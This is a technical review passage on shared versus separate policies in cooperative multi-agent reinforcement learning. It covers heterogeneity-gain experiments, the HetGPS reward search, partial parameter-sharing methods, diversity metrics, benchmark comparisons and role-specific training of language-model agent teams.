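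The football experiment is a drill in which two learning agents start at midfield with a ball between them and the goal. A programmed defender starts behind them and chases the ball. The team earns a reward when the ball moves towards the goal and the defender stays away from it. Amir and colleagues added a second reward, which treats getting close to the ball and getting close to the defender as two tasks. They trained each team for 120 million time steps while gradually raising the defender's speed from zero to its maximum.

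The last column of the table adds a 95% confidence interval for each average, calculated from the published standard deviations and numbers of runs on the assumption that the results are roughly normally distributed.

| Task | Reward | Gain predicted? | Runs | Measured gain ± standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal capture | min/max | yes | 9 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.19 to 0.23 |
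| Tag, 2 against 2 | min/max | yes | 9 | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 3.29 to 3.65 |
| Tag, 2 against 2 | mean/max | yes | 9 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | −0.75 to 1.47 |
| Tag, 2 against 2 | max/max | no | 9 | −0.30 ± 0.15 | −0.42 to −0.18 |
| Football | min/max | yes | 6 | 1.76 ± 0.72 | 1.00 to 2.52 |
| Football | mean/max | yes | 6 | 1.18 ± 0.11 | 1.06 to 1.30 |
| Football | mean/mean | no | 6 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | −0.06 to 0.08 |
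| Football | min/min | no | 6 | −0.08 ± 0.73 | −0.85 to 0.69 |

The sizes are not comparable across tasks, because each task has its own units of reward.

In tag, the separate policies learned to catch both opponents under min/max, while the shared policy concentrated on one. Amir and colleagues also count mean/max as a success for the theory, with a small but positive gain. But the standard deviation is four times the average, so nine runs do not establish that mean/max produces a gain. In the one-step game, the mean/max gain is half the min/max gain. The same ratio in tag would give a mean/max gain of about 1.7, above the whole interval.

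The reliably negative result for max/max needs a different explanation from the one for the agreement games. Under max/max, the team receives the reward as soon as either agent catches either opponent, so the agents do not have to agree on anything. They still have to learn how to chase, and a shared policy learns this from both agents' experience, whereas each separate policy learns from only one agent's.

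It is also unclear how well the theory's table for indivisible effort fits tag, because in that table each agent chooses a single task. If an agent that has caught one opponent can go on to catch the other, its efforts add up to 2. Two identical agents that each caught both opponents would then earn the full min/max reward, and the allocation gain would be zero.

Amir and colleagues repeated the tag experiment with eight chasers and three opponents, training for 30 million time steps in eight runs. Positive gains again appeared where the theory predicts them, but the one that was most likely for min/mean was only 0.112. One of the rewards with no predicted gain produced a measured gain of −0.990, so the separate policies' learning shortfall must have exceeded the shared policy's by at least 0.990. If training eight networks was also slower under the rewards that favour specialists, the positive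 results understate the policy gain.

In football, the separate policies sent one agent to the ball and the other to block the defender. With a shared policy, both agents went for the ball or both went for the defender. Amir and colleagues included the mean/mean and min/min rewards to check that football does not favour separate policies by default. The mean/mean result supports this. The min/min result varies too much to confirm it, since its interval includes gains of up to 0.69. The published description of the min/min reward, that at least one agent should attend to the ball or the defender, also fits max/max better.

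The football reward departs from the theory by adding a reward for moving the ball and also by dividing the effort formula from goal capture by the distance to the target. An agent 1 unit from both the ball and the defender has an effort of 0.5 on each, but an agent 0.1 units from both has an effort of 5 on each. An agent's efforts therefore do not add up to a fixed total, and it can attend to both tasks at once when the defender reaches the ball. The curvature rule still predicted the sign of the gain in this drill, although the theorems do not apply to it.

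The policy gain in tag and football remains unknown. Two agents in different places receive different observations, so if they can see each other, a shared policy could include a rule such as "go for the ball if you are closer to it than your teammate". Testing a team with a shared policy and agent labels would have helped show how much of each gain comes from a shared policy failing to learn such rules. The published code's instructions also give no commands for tag or football, which makes these results harder to reproduce than the others.

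### A search for rewards that favour specialists

Amir and colleagues also turned the question around and searched for rewards that produce a large measured gain. Their method is called Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), or Heterogeneous Environment Design in the first version of the paper. It adjusts a set of environment parameters θ, which could describe the reward, the observations, the physics or the starting state. Each iteration works as follows:

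1. A team with separate policies and a team with a shared policy each play a batch of episodes in the current environment.
2. The algorithm subtracts the shared team's average return from the separate team's to obtain the measured gain.
3. If it is time to update the environment, the algorithm calculates how the measured gain would change with each parameter. It then moves θ a small step in the direction that increases the gain.
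4. If it is time to update the agents, MAPPO trains each team on its own batch.

The algorithm can alternate between several rounds of agent training and several environment updates, or it can train the agents at every iteration and update the environment less often. Reversing the sign in step 3 makes the algorithm search for environments with a small gain.

HetGPS calculates the gradient in step 3 with a differentiable simulator, which can trace the effect of a small parameter change through every step of an episode. PAIRED, an earlier method, instead trains an environment designer by trial and error to find environments where one agent succeeds and another fails. Exact gradients are less noisy than the designer's estimates. For simulators that are not differentiable, Amir and colleagues suggest replacing the gradient with a method such as PAIRED or an evolutionary search, but they did not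 test this.

The paper's own experiments barely needed the differentiable physics, because they changed only the reward in the goal-capture task, and the agents' movements do not depend on the reward while their policies are fixed. The algorithm could therefore differentiate the reward formula at each position the agents visited.

Amir and colleagues report about 25% extra training time. But they also report that one iteration takes 15 seconds without the environment update and 20 seconds with it, which is a 33% increase. Someone who would otherwise train only one kind of team also has to train the second.

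### Results of the search

In the first experiment, both aggregators were soft-max functions, with temperatures *t* (inner) and τ (outer) that started at 0. Over 90 million time steps and 13 runs, HetGPS raised *t* and lowered τ, which made the inner aggregator favour unequal efforts and the outer one favour equal task scores. The final values varied widely because the soft-max hardly changes once its temperature is far from zero.

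A second experiment used power sums, which raise each input to a power before adding. Starting with both exponents at 1 and keeping them between 0.3 and 6, HetGPS raised the inner exponent *p* and lowered the outer exponent *q*. Amir and colleagues conclude that the search rediscovered the rewards that their theory predicts will maximise the gain.

They then repeated the soft-max experiment from the opposite end, with *t* = −5 and τ = 5, in three runs:

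| Time steps (millions) | Inner temperature *t* | Outer temperature τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 5 |
| 50 | 13.3 ± 2.2 | −10.3 ± 1.7 |
| 75 | 18.9 ± 4.0 | −14.6 ± 2.2 |
| 100 | 23.0 ± 5.7 | −17.2 ± 2.4 |

Both temperatures changed sign in the first half of training and were still moving at the end. Amir and colleagues found no case in which HetGPS failed to converge, but they note that it is not guaranteed to reach the best parameters and could oscillate in some environments.

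For the power sums, the direction of the search is consistent with the allocation gain. With two agents and two tasks, specialists earn 2 when *p* is at least 1 and *q* is at most 1. If *pq* is below 1, the best identical team divides its effort equally between the tasks and earns 2^(1 + *q* − *pq*). Otherwise, it puts everyone on one task and earns 2^*q*. At the starting values, both kinds of team earn 2. At *q* = 0.3, the gain grows until *p* reaches about 3.3, then stays at 2 − 2^0.3 ≈ 0.77. The allocation gain therefore explains why *q* should fall and why *p* should rise to about 3.3, but not why *p* should rise further.

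### Whether the search finds a true gain

HetGPS maximises the measured gain, which it can also increase by making the shared policy's learning shortfall larger. In the earlier invented example, the labelled team had only half learned its roles and scored 0.52, while separate policies scored 0.905. If HetGPS could multiply the reward in that game by θ, the measured gain would be 0.385 × θ. The algorithm would therefore keep raising θ, although the policy gain is zero for every value of θ.

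This would not happen if both teams had reached their best returns. At a maximum, a small change in policy has almost no effect on the return, so the gradient in step 3 would be the gradient of the policy gain itself. But HetGPS starts with untrained teams and changes the environment while they are still learning.

The start of the soft-max experiment shows how much this matters. With both temperatures at 0, the reward is the average of all the efforts. It equals 0.5 whatever the agents do, so neither team has anything to learn. HetGPS can still change the temperatures, because the derivative of a soft-max at temperature 0 is the variance of its inputs. The gradients of the measured gain are therefore

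- for *t*, the average variance of effort between agents in the separate team, minus the same variance in the shared team;
- for τ, the variance of the task scores in the separate team, minus the same variance in the shared team.

Suppose the two untrained separate policies happen to move their agents apart, with efforts of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Suppose also that the shared policy moves both agents the same way, with efforts of (0.7, 0.3) each. The separate agents differ, with a variance of 0.04 on each task, but their task scores are equal. The shared agents do not differ, but their task scores are 0.7 and 0.3, also with a variance of 0.04. The gradient is +0.04 for *t* and −0.04 for τ, so before either team has learned anything, HetGPS moves towards the reward that Amir and colleagues expected.

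The later fall in τ also has little effect on the allocation gain. With two agents and two tasks, that gain is *eᵗ*/(*eᵗ* + 1) − 1/2 for every positive *t* and every τ of 0 or below. Lowering τ from 0 to −10 doesn't change it, because two specialists have equal task scores and the best identical team also divides its effort equally. But if a shared team is stuck at an effort split of (0.7, 0.3), its reward falls from 0.5 at τ = 0 to 0.31 at τ = −10. The measured gain then rises by 0.19, entirely because the shared team's reward falls.

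Goal capture is more complicated than this one-step calculation. The agents pass through unequal positions on the way to their goals, so the best attainable returns may also depend on τ. But when *t* is high, the mean/max and min/max rewards are the two ends of the range that HetGPS explored, from τ = 0 to a very negative τ. Amir and colleagues say the gain is larger under min/max because learning is harder with shared policies. If so, HetGPS lowered τ at least partly because this made learning harder for the shared team.

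The search from the opposite end raises the same doubt. For two agents, the allocation gain is exactly zero whenever *t* is 0 or below, so it cannot move HetGPS away from *t* = −5, but the difference between the trained teams can. At *t* = −5 and τ = 5, the team earns most when both agents gather at one goal, and separate policies are slower to learn this. Raising *t* reduces the penalty for being apart, which shrinks the separate team's shortfall.

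Searching for a small gain carries the opposite risk. The measured gain can fall below zero even though the policy gain cannot, so the algorithm would not stop at rewards where a shared policy is good enough and could continue towards rewards under which separate policies learn badly. Stopping the search when the measured gain reaches zero would not solve this, because a positive policy gain can be cancelled out if the separate policies have a larger shortfall than the shared policy.

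To check a reward found by HetGPS, a user could hold it fixed, train both teams from scratch for much longer, and add a shared policy with labels. In small games like those above, the user could also calculate the allocation gain directly. If the measured gain shrinks with longer training while the separate team's return stays the same, the search found a reward that a shared policy is slow to learn.

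### From the reward to the result of learning

Amir and colleagues list as an open question whether there is a formal link between a reward's structure and the return that learning converges to. The allocation gain alone cannot provide that link, because it is zero under max/min for both four and eight agents, yet the gain measured after 12 million plays was 0 with four agents and −0.75 with eight.

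Their first theorem supplies part of it for smooth rewards. The published proof rearranges the whole team's effort, but the smaller change described earlier is more useful here. If the best identical allocation uses at least two tasks, two agents can raise the reward by shifting a little effort between two of those tasks in opposite directions. At that allocation, no agent can gain to first order by changing its own effort, so the gradient is zero, but the reward curves upward in the direction of the swap. This is a saddle point, like the one in the two-taxi example. Separate policies that start near it with slight differences will therefore usually move apart.

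The swap does not determine whether the agents go on to reach the best division of labour or stop at a worse one that no agent can improve alone, as in the game with ten robots. The argument also assumes exact gradients, whereas real agents estimate theirs from sampled play. In the eight-agent agreement game, nearly every sampled play earned no reward, so the estimates contained almost no information about how the agents should change their policies.

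## Partial parameter sharing and benchmark comparisons

Amir and colleagues compared the two extremes, one network for the whole team and one for each agent. Several algorithms between these extremes let agents learn from one another's experience while still allowing them to behave differently. The main design choice is which weights the agents share.

### Grouping agents before training

A simple compromise is to give each group of similar agents its own network, with no weights shared between groups. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, proposed selective parameter sharing (SePS), which forms the groups at the start of training. The algorithm compares how the environment responds to each agent's actions and what rewards follow, then clusters agents with similar results. The user chooses the number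 of clusters.

Christianos and colleagues studied whether such groups are needed in Blind-Particle Spread, where agents cannot see their own colour. They kept the number of agents fixed, increased the number of colours, and compared separate policies with shared policies, with and without labels. They also widened the labelled network as they added colours. They attribute the labelled network's difficulties to interference between the agents' updates rather than too few weights. Under SePS, agents that share weights should also share a colour, which removes most of the conflict.

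SePS can detect differences that already exist in the environment, such as colours or bodies, but not roles that interchangeable agents have to invent. In the coverage game, choosing task A has the same consequences for both agents. If SePS puts them in one group, their shared policy earns at most 0.5. A user could get two networks by asking for two clusters, but would have to know beforehand that the team needed two roles.

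### Masks and copied neurons

Li, Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Kaleidoscope*, decide weight by weight what the agents share. Agent *i* uses the weights

θᵢ = θ₀ ⊙ *M*ᵢ,

where θ₀ is a common set of weights, *M*ᵢ is the agent's mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each agent has a threshold for every weight, and its mask keeps the weight only if the weight's absolute value is above that threshold. Suppose a common weight is 0.4 and two agents have thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5. The first agent uses 0.4 and the second uses 0. Neither can use −0.4, so the agents differ only in which connections they drop.

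Training adjusts the thresholds together with the weights and adds a bonus for differing masks. For each pair of agents, the bonus is the total size of the weights that one agent keeps and the other drops. Agents tend to drop more and more weights over time, so the algorithm periodically restarts some of the weights that every agent has dropped.

Li, Pan and Zhang report that partial sharing with masks performed better overall than full sharing, separate networks or earlier kinds of partial sharing across eleven scenarios from three benchmarks. In a game with two prey, predators with a shared policy all chased the same one, while predators with masks split into two groups.

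The bonus contributed most to these results. Without it, masking lowered performance, so learned masks alone did not produce useful roles. In the simulated-robot tasks, Kaleidoscope also used masks to build several critics from one network. Replacing these with two ordinary critics lowered the reward from the start of training, so part of Kaleidoscope's lead there comes from its critics rather than from differences between the agents' policies.

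*GradPS* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a shared network and identifies "futile neurons", whose updates cancel out because the agents' gradients conflict. It makes several copies of each futile neuron and assigns each copy to a group of agents whose gradients conflict little. The agents continue to share the other neurons.

The two taxis with a labelled network show how this can help. Their gradients cancel on the *k* observation weights, so only the label weights make their policies differ. If each taxi has its own copy of the neuron that scores the work trip, its observation weights can change as well. With *k* = 16, each taxi's score for that trip then changes 17 times as much per update, and noise in one taxi's gradient no longer affects the other's score. But the taxis stop learning from each other's experience at that neuron.

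*HPS* traces the conflict more narrowly to the length of each neuron's weight vector. It splits each gradient into a part that changes the vector's direction and a part that changes its length, and finds that agents largely agree on the direction but disagree on the length. The method therefore keeps every shared weight vector at length 1 and gives each agent its own multipliers. If this diagnosis is right, methods that split the network into separate parts discard updates on which the agents agree.

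### Regrouping agents during training

SePS fixes its groups before the agents have learned anything. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, regroup the agents throughout training. They define the distance between agents *i* and *j* as

*d*ᵢⱼ = ∫ *D*(*F*ᵢ(·|*x*), *F*ⱼ(·|*x*)) *p*(*x*) d*x*.

Here *F*ᵢ(·|*x*) gives the probabilities of what follows for agent *i* in situation *x*, *D* measures the difference between two probability distributions, and *p*(*x*) gives more weight to common situations. The choice of *F* determines whether the distance compares what agents observe, how the environment affects them, how they affect the rest of the environment, what rewards they receive or how they act.

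Their algorithm, HetDPS, combines the properties that come from the environment into one distance. After every *T* updates, it does the following:

1. A network learns from recent experience to predict what happens to each agent, and the algorithm compares the network's internal descriptions of the agents.
2. A clustering method groups the agents, without a preset number of groups.
3. The algorithm matches the new groups to the old ones to decide which weights each new group inherits.

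Hu and colleagues tested HetDPS on StarCraft maps with several types of unit. On the easier maps 3s5z and MMM, the measured distances often did not match the unit types, and on MMM the agents tended towards the same policy. On the harder maps 3s5z_vs_3s6z and MMM2, the distances matched the types closely. Units with different bodies or weapons therefore do not always need different policies.

Hu and colleagues report that units of the same type also came to differ through their experience in battle. In the coverage game, however, experience does not distinguish two agents that start with one shared policy. Both agents earn the same average reward as each other after choosing A, and likewise after choosing B. Apart from noise, the distance between them is zero, so the algorithm has no basis for separating them.

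In four tasks where agents had to find landmarks of their own colour, changing the interval between regroupings from 20 to 2,000 updates made little difference to the reward. Hu and colleagues conclude that the interval needs no tuning. The result also suggests that frequent regrouping added little, because an interval of 2,000 allows only two regroupings in a training run of about 5,000 updates.

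HetDPS's measurements slow training. It ran at 0.712 times the speed of full sharing, so the same number of updates took about 40% longer. Separate networks took only about 5% longer than full sharing, so their main disadvantage, at least in this implementation, was the loss of pooled experience rather than the extra computation.

### Measuring a team's diversity

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025), in *System Neural Diversity*, measure how differently agents act by giving their policies the same observations. Their policies output a normal distribution over continuous actions, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For one observation and a one-dimensional action, the Wasserstein distance between two such policies is

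*W*₂ = √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²).

Averaging this over observations from test episodes gives the behavioural distance *d*(*i*, *j*). System Neural Diversity (SND) is the average distance over all pairs in a team of *n* agents:

SND = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × (sum of *d*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs).

Two agents form only one pair, so their SND is *d*(1, 2). Suppose both have the same standard deviation and we test them on two observations. On the first, their mean actions are 0.8 and 0, so the distance is 0.8. On the second, both have a mean of 0.5, so the distance is 0. Their SND is the average, 0.4. If a third agent copies the second, the three pairwise distances are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and the SND falls to 0.27.

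SND is designed to fall in this way when agents duplicate one another. When Bettini and colleagues sent half of a team to each of two goals, SND was 1.49 with two agents and 0.81 with eight. Adding agents that all differ equally from one another leaves SND unchanged.

A shared policy without labels always has an SND of 0, even if its agents take different roles because they see different things.

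### Fixing diversity at a chosen level

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turn this measurement into a constraint. Their method, Diversity Control (DiCo), builds each policy from a shared part π_h and an individual deviation δᵢ:

πᵢ(*o*) = π_h(*o*) + (target SND / SND of the deviations) × δᵢ(*o*).

Suppose the shared part outputs 0.5 for some observation, and two agents' deviations are 0.3 and −0.1, which are 0.4 apart. If 0.4 is also their average distance and the target is 0.8, DiCo doubles the deviations, and the agents output 1.1 and 0.3. The shared part cancels when we subtract one output from the other, so doubling the deviations doubles every distance, and the new average distance is exactly 0.8. With a target of 0, the deviations disappear and the agents share one policy.

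The match is exact only for the observations used to calculate the average. During training, DiCo estimates that average from the current batch of data and smooths it over time. Action limits can also reduce the distance. If the environment caps actions at 1, the first agent's action of 1.1 becomes 1 and the distance drops to 0.7.

DiCo fixes the average distance between the agents' policies, but the agents learn in which situations to differ. In a navigation task, two agents learned to act most differently when they were between their goals and needed to move in opposite directions, and to act alike when both goals lay in the same direction.

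Bettini and colleagues also tested DiCo on Dispersion, the task with four agents and four pieces of food. With a diversity target of 6, the agents learned the best policy faster than unconstrained agents did. At the end of training, two of the unconstrained agents sometimes still pursued the same food. The constraint thus reduced a learning shortfall, as it did in the chase described earlier. In another task, Reverse Transport, training improved when the target was set below the diversity that unconstrained agents reached. The user therefore has to know how much diversity a task needs, or train repeatedly at different levels to find out.

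### Why high diversity does not imply a gain

SND measures how diverse one team is, while the heterogeneity gain compares the rewards of two kinds of team. A team can therefore have a higher SND without earning more. Suppose two robots push a cart and earn the most when their forces add up to 1. Forces of 0.5 and 0.5 (SND 0) and forces of 1.5 and −0.5 (SND 2) both earn that maximum.

In the trained example of the joined robots with the off-centre load, both kinds of team solved the task, so the measured gain was zero. The separate policies still developed a clearly higher SND.

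SND and policy gain differ even more when a shared network receives agent labels. In another navigation task, four agents each had their own goal, and averaging the published distances between their policies gives an SND of 1.44. A shared network with labels could reproduce the same four policies and their SND, so the policy gain is 0.

A large gain can also accompany falling diversity. When two joined robots of different sizes had to pass through two gaps of different sizes, only the team with separate policies got through. Its SND fell during training because the robots needed to act differently only while lining up with their gaps. SND averages over all observations, so it can be small even when a brief difference in behavior decides the outcome. It also depends on the units of action, since doubling every action doubles SND.

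### Benchmarks with similar agents

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is the most common test for teams of similar agents, although some of its maps mix unit types. Much of the debate over parameter sharing involves comparing MAPPO and HAPPO on SMAC. MAPPO usually trains a shared policy, while HAPPO trains separate policies and updates them one at a time.

Kuba and colleagues found in 2021 that the three maps they tried were too easy to show a difference between the methods. They noted that algorithms with shared policies already won every game on most SMAC maps, including some with mixed units. On such maps, diverse policies cannot raise the win rate.

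*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended the comparison to ten harder maps, where HAPPO matched or outperformed MAPPO without sharing weights. This suggests that separate policies need not perform badly, though it doesn't show that they are better than shared ones, because HAPPO also updates agents differently. Yu and colleagues had found that separate policies trained with MAPPO fell far behind on some maps, and HAPPO may have closed much of that gap.

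*Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reported less favourable results for HAPPO, which converged to poorer outcomes on three hard maps, including 5m_vs_6m and 6h_vs_8z, where all the team's units are the same type. A related algorithm that rewards agents for keeping their actions random won more than 90% of games on seven of eight maps. HAPPO's separate policies could in principle have matched these results, so its lower win rates were another shortfall in learning.

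HAPPO becomes less reliable when its agents share weights. In Le and Ta's 2026 tests with shared policies, its results varied more than those of any other method in all three environments, and some runs on MMM2 did not converge. HAPPO's theory assumes that one agent can change its policy while the others keep theirs, but updating shared weights changes every agent's policy. *FP3O* (2023) proves that a different update rule can guarantee that the return never falls, with or without sharing. Like HAPPO's guarantee, this does not ensure that the team reaches the best outcome.

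SMACv2, a later version of SMAC, randomises unit types, so an agent may control a different type in each episode. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that HAPPO and MAPPO performed similarly on five of its maps. Separate weights are less useful here because they are assigned by an agent's position in the list rather than by unit type. In Kaleidoscope, Li, Pan and Zhang addressed this by giving each unit type its own mask.

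### Benchmarks with different bodies or tasks

Separate policies might be more useful in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where agents control different joints of one robot. Kuba and colleagues reported that HAPPO outperformed MAPPO with a shared policy in every scenario they tried, and concluded that this benchmark requires different policies. As on SMAC, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the two algorithms also differ in other ways. However, sharing weights did hurt HAPPO in the direct test described earlier.

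Li, Pan and Zhang found that a shared network with labels generally outperformed separate networks, including on Multi-Agent MuJoCo. They attribute this to the shared network learning from every agent's experience. The one exception was Ant-v2-4x2, in which each agent controls one leg of a four-legged robot. Separate networks did better there, and a difference in bodies cannot explain this because the legs are mechanically alike.

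Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams with MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drone swarms, traffic and power grids. They turned parameter sharing on or off while keeping the other settings at their defaults, and ran each version five times. This isolates the effect of sharing better than comparing HAPPO with MAPPO does.

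Parameter sharing often lowered performance, and the overall difference was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). However, the test seems to combine ordinary reward, reward under disturbances and the ability to recover from disturbances, because its 161 degrees of freedom match 18 tasks × 3 algorithms × 3 measures, minus one. The result therefore does not show how much sharing lowered ordinary reward alone, and the three measures are not independent because they come from the same trained teams.

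Li, Mao and colleagues also tested sharing on three standard benchmarks, and it improved results only on SMAC. They recommend sharing for homogeneous agents and separate policies for heterogeneous ones. Their traffic tasks show how hard this advice is to apply. The agents had identical observation and action spaces, but sharing still hurt performance, which the researchers attribute to the need for different strategies. For example, two traffic lights can have the same sensors and controls but face different traffic.

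In *CocoRNA*, sharing parameters slightly reduced performance whether the agents divided an RNA molecule by position or by type of structure. Each comparison used six training runs.

The most extreme recent result comes from the Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge (HeMAC), where drones chase moving targets and observers help the drones see them. LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, trained teams of two drones and two observers. IPPO gave each agent its own policy and critic. Another method, rotating policy training, varied each agent's teammates. The table shows average rewards and standard deviations.

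| Training method | With the usual teammates | With an unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared PPO | −4.20 ± 24.71 | 6.00 ± 35.93 |
| IPPO | 125.06 ± 141.62 | 129.38 ± 153.70 |
| Rotating policy training | 153.38 ± 157.39 | 174.52 ± 180.29 |

The shared policy barely improved during training. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that it struggled to handle different types of agent, but their shared team used one network for both drones and another for both observers, so no network had to control more than one type. The comparison therefore tests policy sharing between two agents of the same type, not across the whole team.

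This result also does not show that a shared policy must fail in HeMAC. Two drones in different places receive different observations, so the same policy can send them after different targets. Each shared network also learned from two agents' experience. A reward that stays near zero under these conditions suggests a problem with training or its settings. LeRoy and Kolb do not give the number of training runs, and the agents had different reward structures, so the difference of about 129 does not measure the gain for a team with one common reward.

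### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A shared network pools the experience of all its agents, so experimenters have to decide what counts as equal training. Comparing teams after the same number of environment steps measures which learns more from the same amount of play, but it does not measure the policy gain if the separate networks are still improving when training ends. To estimate that gain, experimenters need to train both teams until their returns level off, then repeat the training to check that the result does not depend on one lucky run.

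A comparison of shared and separate networks can also match either the total number of weights or the size of the network each agent uses. Four separate networks with hidden layers of 64 units have as many weights between those layers as one network with layers of 128 units. Widening the shared network to 128 units matches that total but gives each agent a larger network. Testing the shared network at both widths shows whether its size affects the results. Tessera and colleagues controlled the number of weights in their small games, and Christianos and colleagues included a wider labelled network.

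Parameter counts can also be misleading for partial sharing. If Kaleidoscope has ten agents and a network of 10,000 weights, it trains those weights and 100,000 thresholds, for a total of 110,000 parameters. That is more than the 100,000 weights in ten separate networks, although the agents use fewer weights when they act.

Tuning can affect performance more than the choice between shared and separate policies. Li, Mao and colleagues raised cooperative performance by an average of 52.6% by choosing the best settings for each task, and in 9 of their 18 tasks the settings mattered more than the algorithm. Identical settings may not make the comparison fair, because a shared network and ten separate ones may need different learning rates. Each kind of team should get the same number of tuning trials, with five diversity targets for DiCo counting as five trials. New training runs should then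 use the chosen settings.

Both teams also need the same observations. If separate policies can learn from experience which body they control, one version of the shared policy should receive the body type or an agent label. Results for the shared policy without this information are still useful, because they show how much of the gap comes from missing information and how much from learning.

Finally, the evaluation must treat random policies consistently. In the coverage game without labels, switching from sampled actions to the most probable ones can double the measured gain from 0.5 to 1, even though the trained networks are unchanged.

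## Shared and role-specific training of language-model agents

Teams of language-model agents can also use shared or separate policies. For example, if one agent writes code and another tests it, engineers can train one model for both roles or a separate model for each. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training such teams, supports both options and also lets groups of related roles share a model.

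A role prompt is text placed before an agent's other input, such as an instruction to write unit tests. When all the agents share a model, the role prompt works as an agent label, so a large enough model can match the best separate policies, as it can with other labels. Role prompts have an advantage over the labels in the earlier experiments because a pretrained language model already responds differently when told to write code or to test it, whereas an untrained network has to learn what "agent 2" should do.

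Engineers often train a small adapter instead of the whole model. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix *W* frozen and trains two thin matrices *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. The rank, the number of columns in *B*, limits the changes the adapter can make to *W*. One small adapter may therefore be unable to reproduce several role-specific ones, so the policy gain can be positive even with role prompts. *ExRole* (2026) describes an intermediate design in which all roles share one adapter but each uses different parts of it.

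### One bit of distinction

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a label has to contain in *Theory of Scene*. Two copies of one language model had ten steps to collect eight targets. They chose at the same time and could not exchange messages. Competitive targets required the agents to choose differently, as in the coverage game, while cooperative targets required both to choose the same one.

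The models received no training in this experiment. Each agent was prompted to work out whether the task required dividing the targets or meeting at them, and then to use its role to find its own part. The table shows how often the agents collected everything when the model's output was not random (temperature 0).

| What distinguishes the agents | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
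| Nothing | 0.7% | 100% | 8.0% |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both pairs of labels carry one bit of information, so the difference between 92.7% and 100% comes from how the model responds to the words. Without the reasoning instructions, agents called Leader and Follower completed no competitive episode at temperature 0, because they chose the same target and, after each collision, changed their choices in the same way.

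Randomness helped the unlabelled agents surprisingly little. At temperature 1, they completed 11.3% of the competitive episodes. Yuan and colleagues calculate that identical agents can finish in the minimum four steps with probability at most 0.27, but the agents had ten steps. If each chose uniformly among the remaining targets, they would choose differently with probability 7/8 at first, then 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2 as the targets ran out. They could collide six times and still finish, so they would succeed about 98% of the time. A label can therefore raise the best success rate by only about 2 percentage points when agents can choose randomly. Most of the observed gap arose because the unlabelled models did not spread their choices evenly.

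### A searcher and a generator

In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained two agents to answer questions using Wikipedia. The searcher sends up to four queries and decides when to stop, and the generator answers from the retrieved documents. The searcher earns a reward if the documents are sufficient and the generator does not decline to answer. The generator earns a reward for answering correctly from sufficient documents or for declining when they are insufficient. The two agents therefore train on different rewards, although the final test scores them as a team.

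The comparison was between one shared adapter of rank 64 and two dedicated adapters of rank 32 each, which together have the same number of trainable weights. On Qwen3-8B, the shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the dedicated adapters overtook it and their lead kept growing. Averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks, the dedicated adapters gave exactly the right answer 46.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the shared adapter. On Qwen2.5-7B, the dedicated adapters scored 39.8% and the shared adapter 38.5%. The dedicated adapters scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks with each model.

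Park and colleagues suggest that the roles first learn from each other's experience and later interfere with each other, but they did not measure the gradients. On Qwen3-8B, the shared adapter's learning rate was also five times the dedicated searcher's, which could by itself make the shared adapter improve faster at first but perform worse by the end of training.

Sharing a model also hurt performance less than limiting the number of trainable weights. When Park and colleagues trained all the weights of one shared model, it scored 47.2% with Qwen3-8B and 42.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, more than the dedicated adapters did.

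### Coding, mathematics and planning

*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and role-specific policies on nine benchmarks. In the coding tasks, one agent wrote a program and the other wrote tests for it. In mathematics, one agent reasoned directly and the other used a code interpreter. Each agent's reward combined the team's result with a score for its own work.

AT-GRPO adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a team, later prompts contain the conversation so far, so responses from different conversations are not comparable. AT-GRPO therefore samples four responses from each agent at every turn, compares each agent's four only with one another, and continues from the best one.

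| Benchmark (% solved) | 1.7B model, shared | 1.7B model, role-specific | 8B model, shared | 8B model, role-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS (code) | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests (code) | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
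| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| Plan-Path (planning) | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| Sokoban (game) | 10.0 | 11.5 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Sudoku (game) | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

Role-specific policies matched or beat shared policies on every coding benchmark. For the smaller model, their average advantage was 2.37 points across APPS, LiveCodeBench and CodeContests. Zhao and colleagues report 3.05 points, but that average leaves out APPS.

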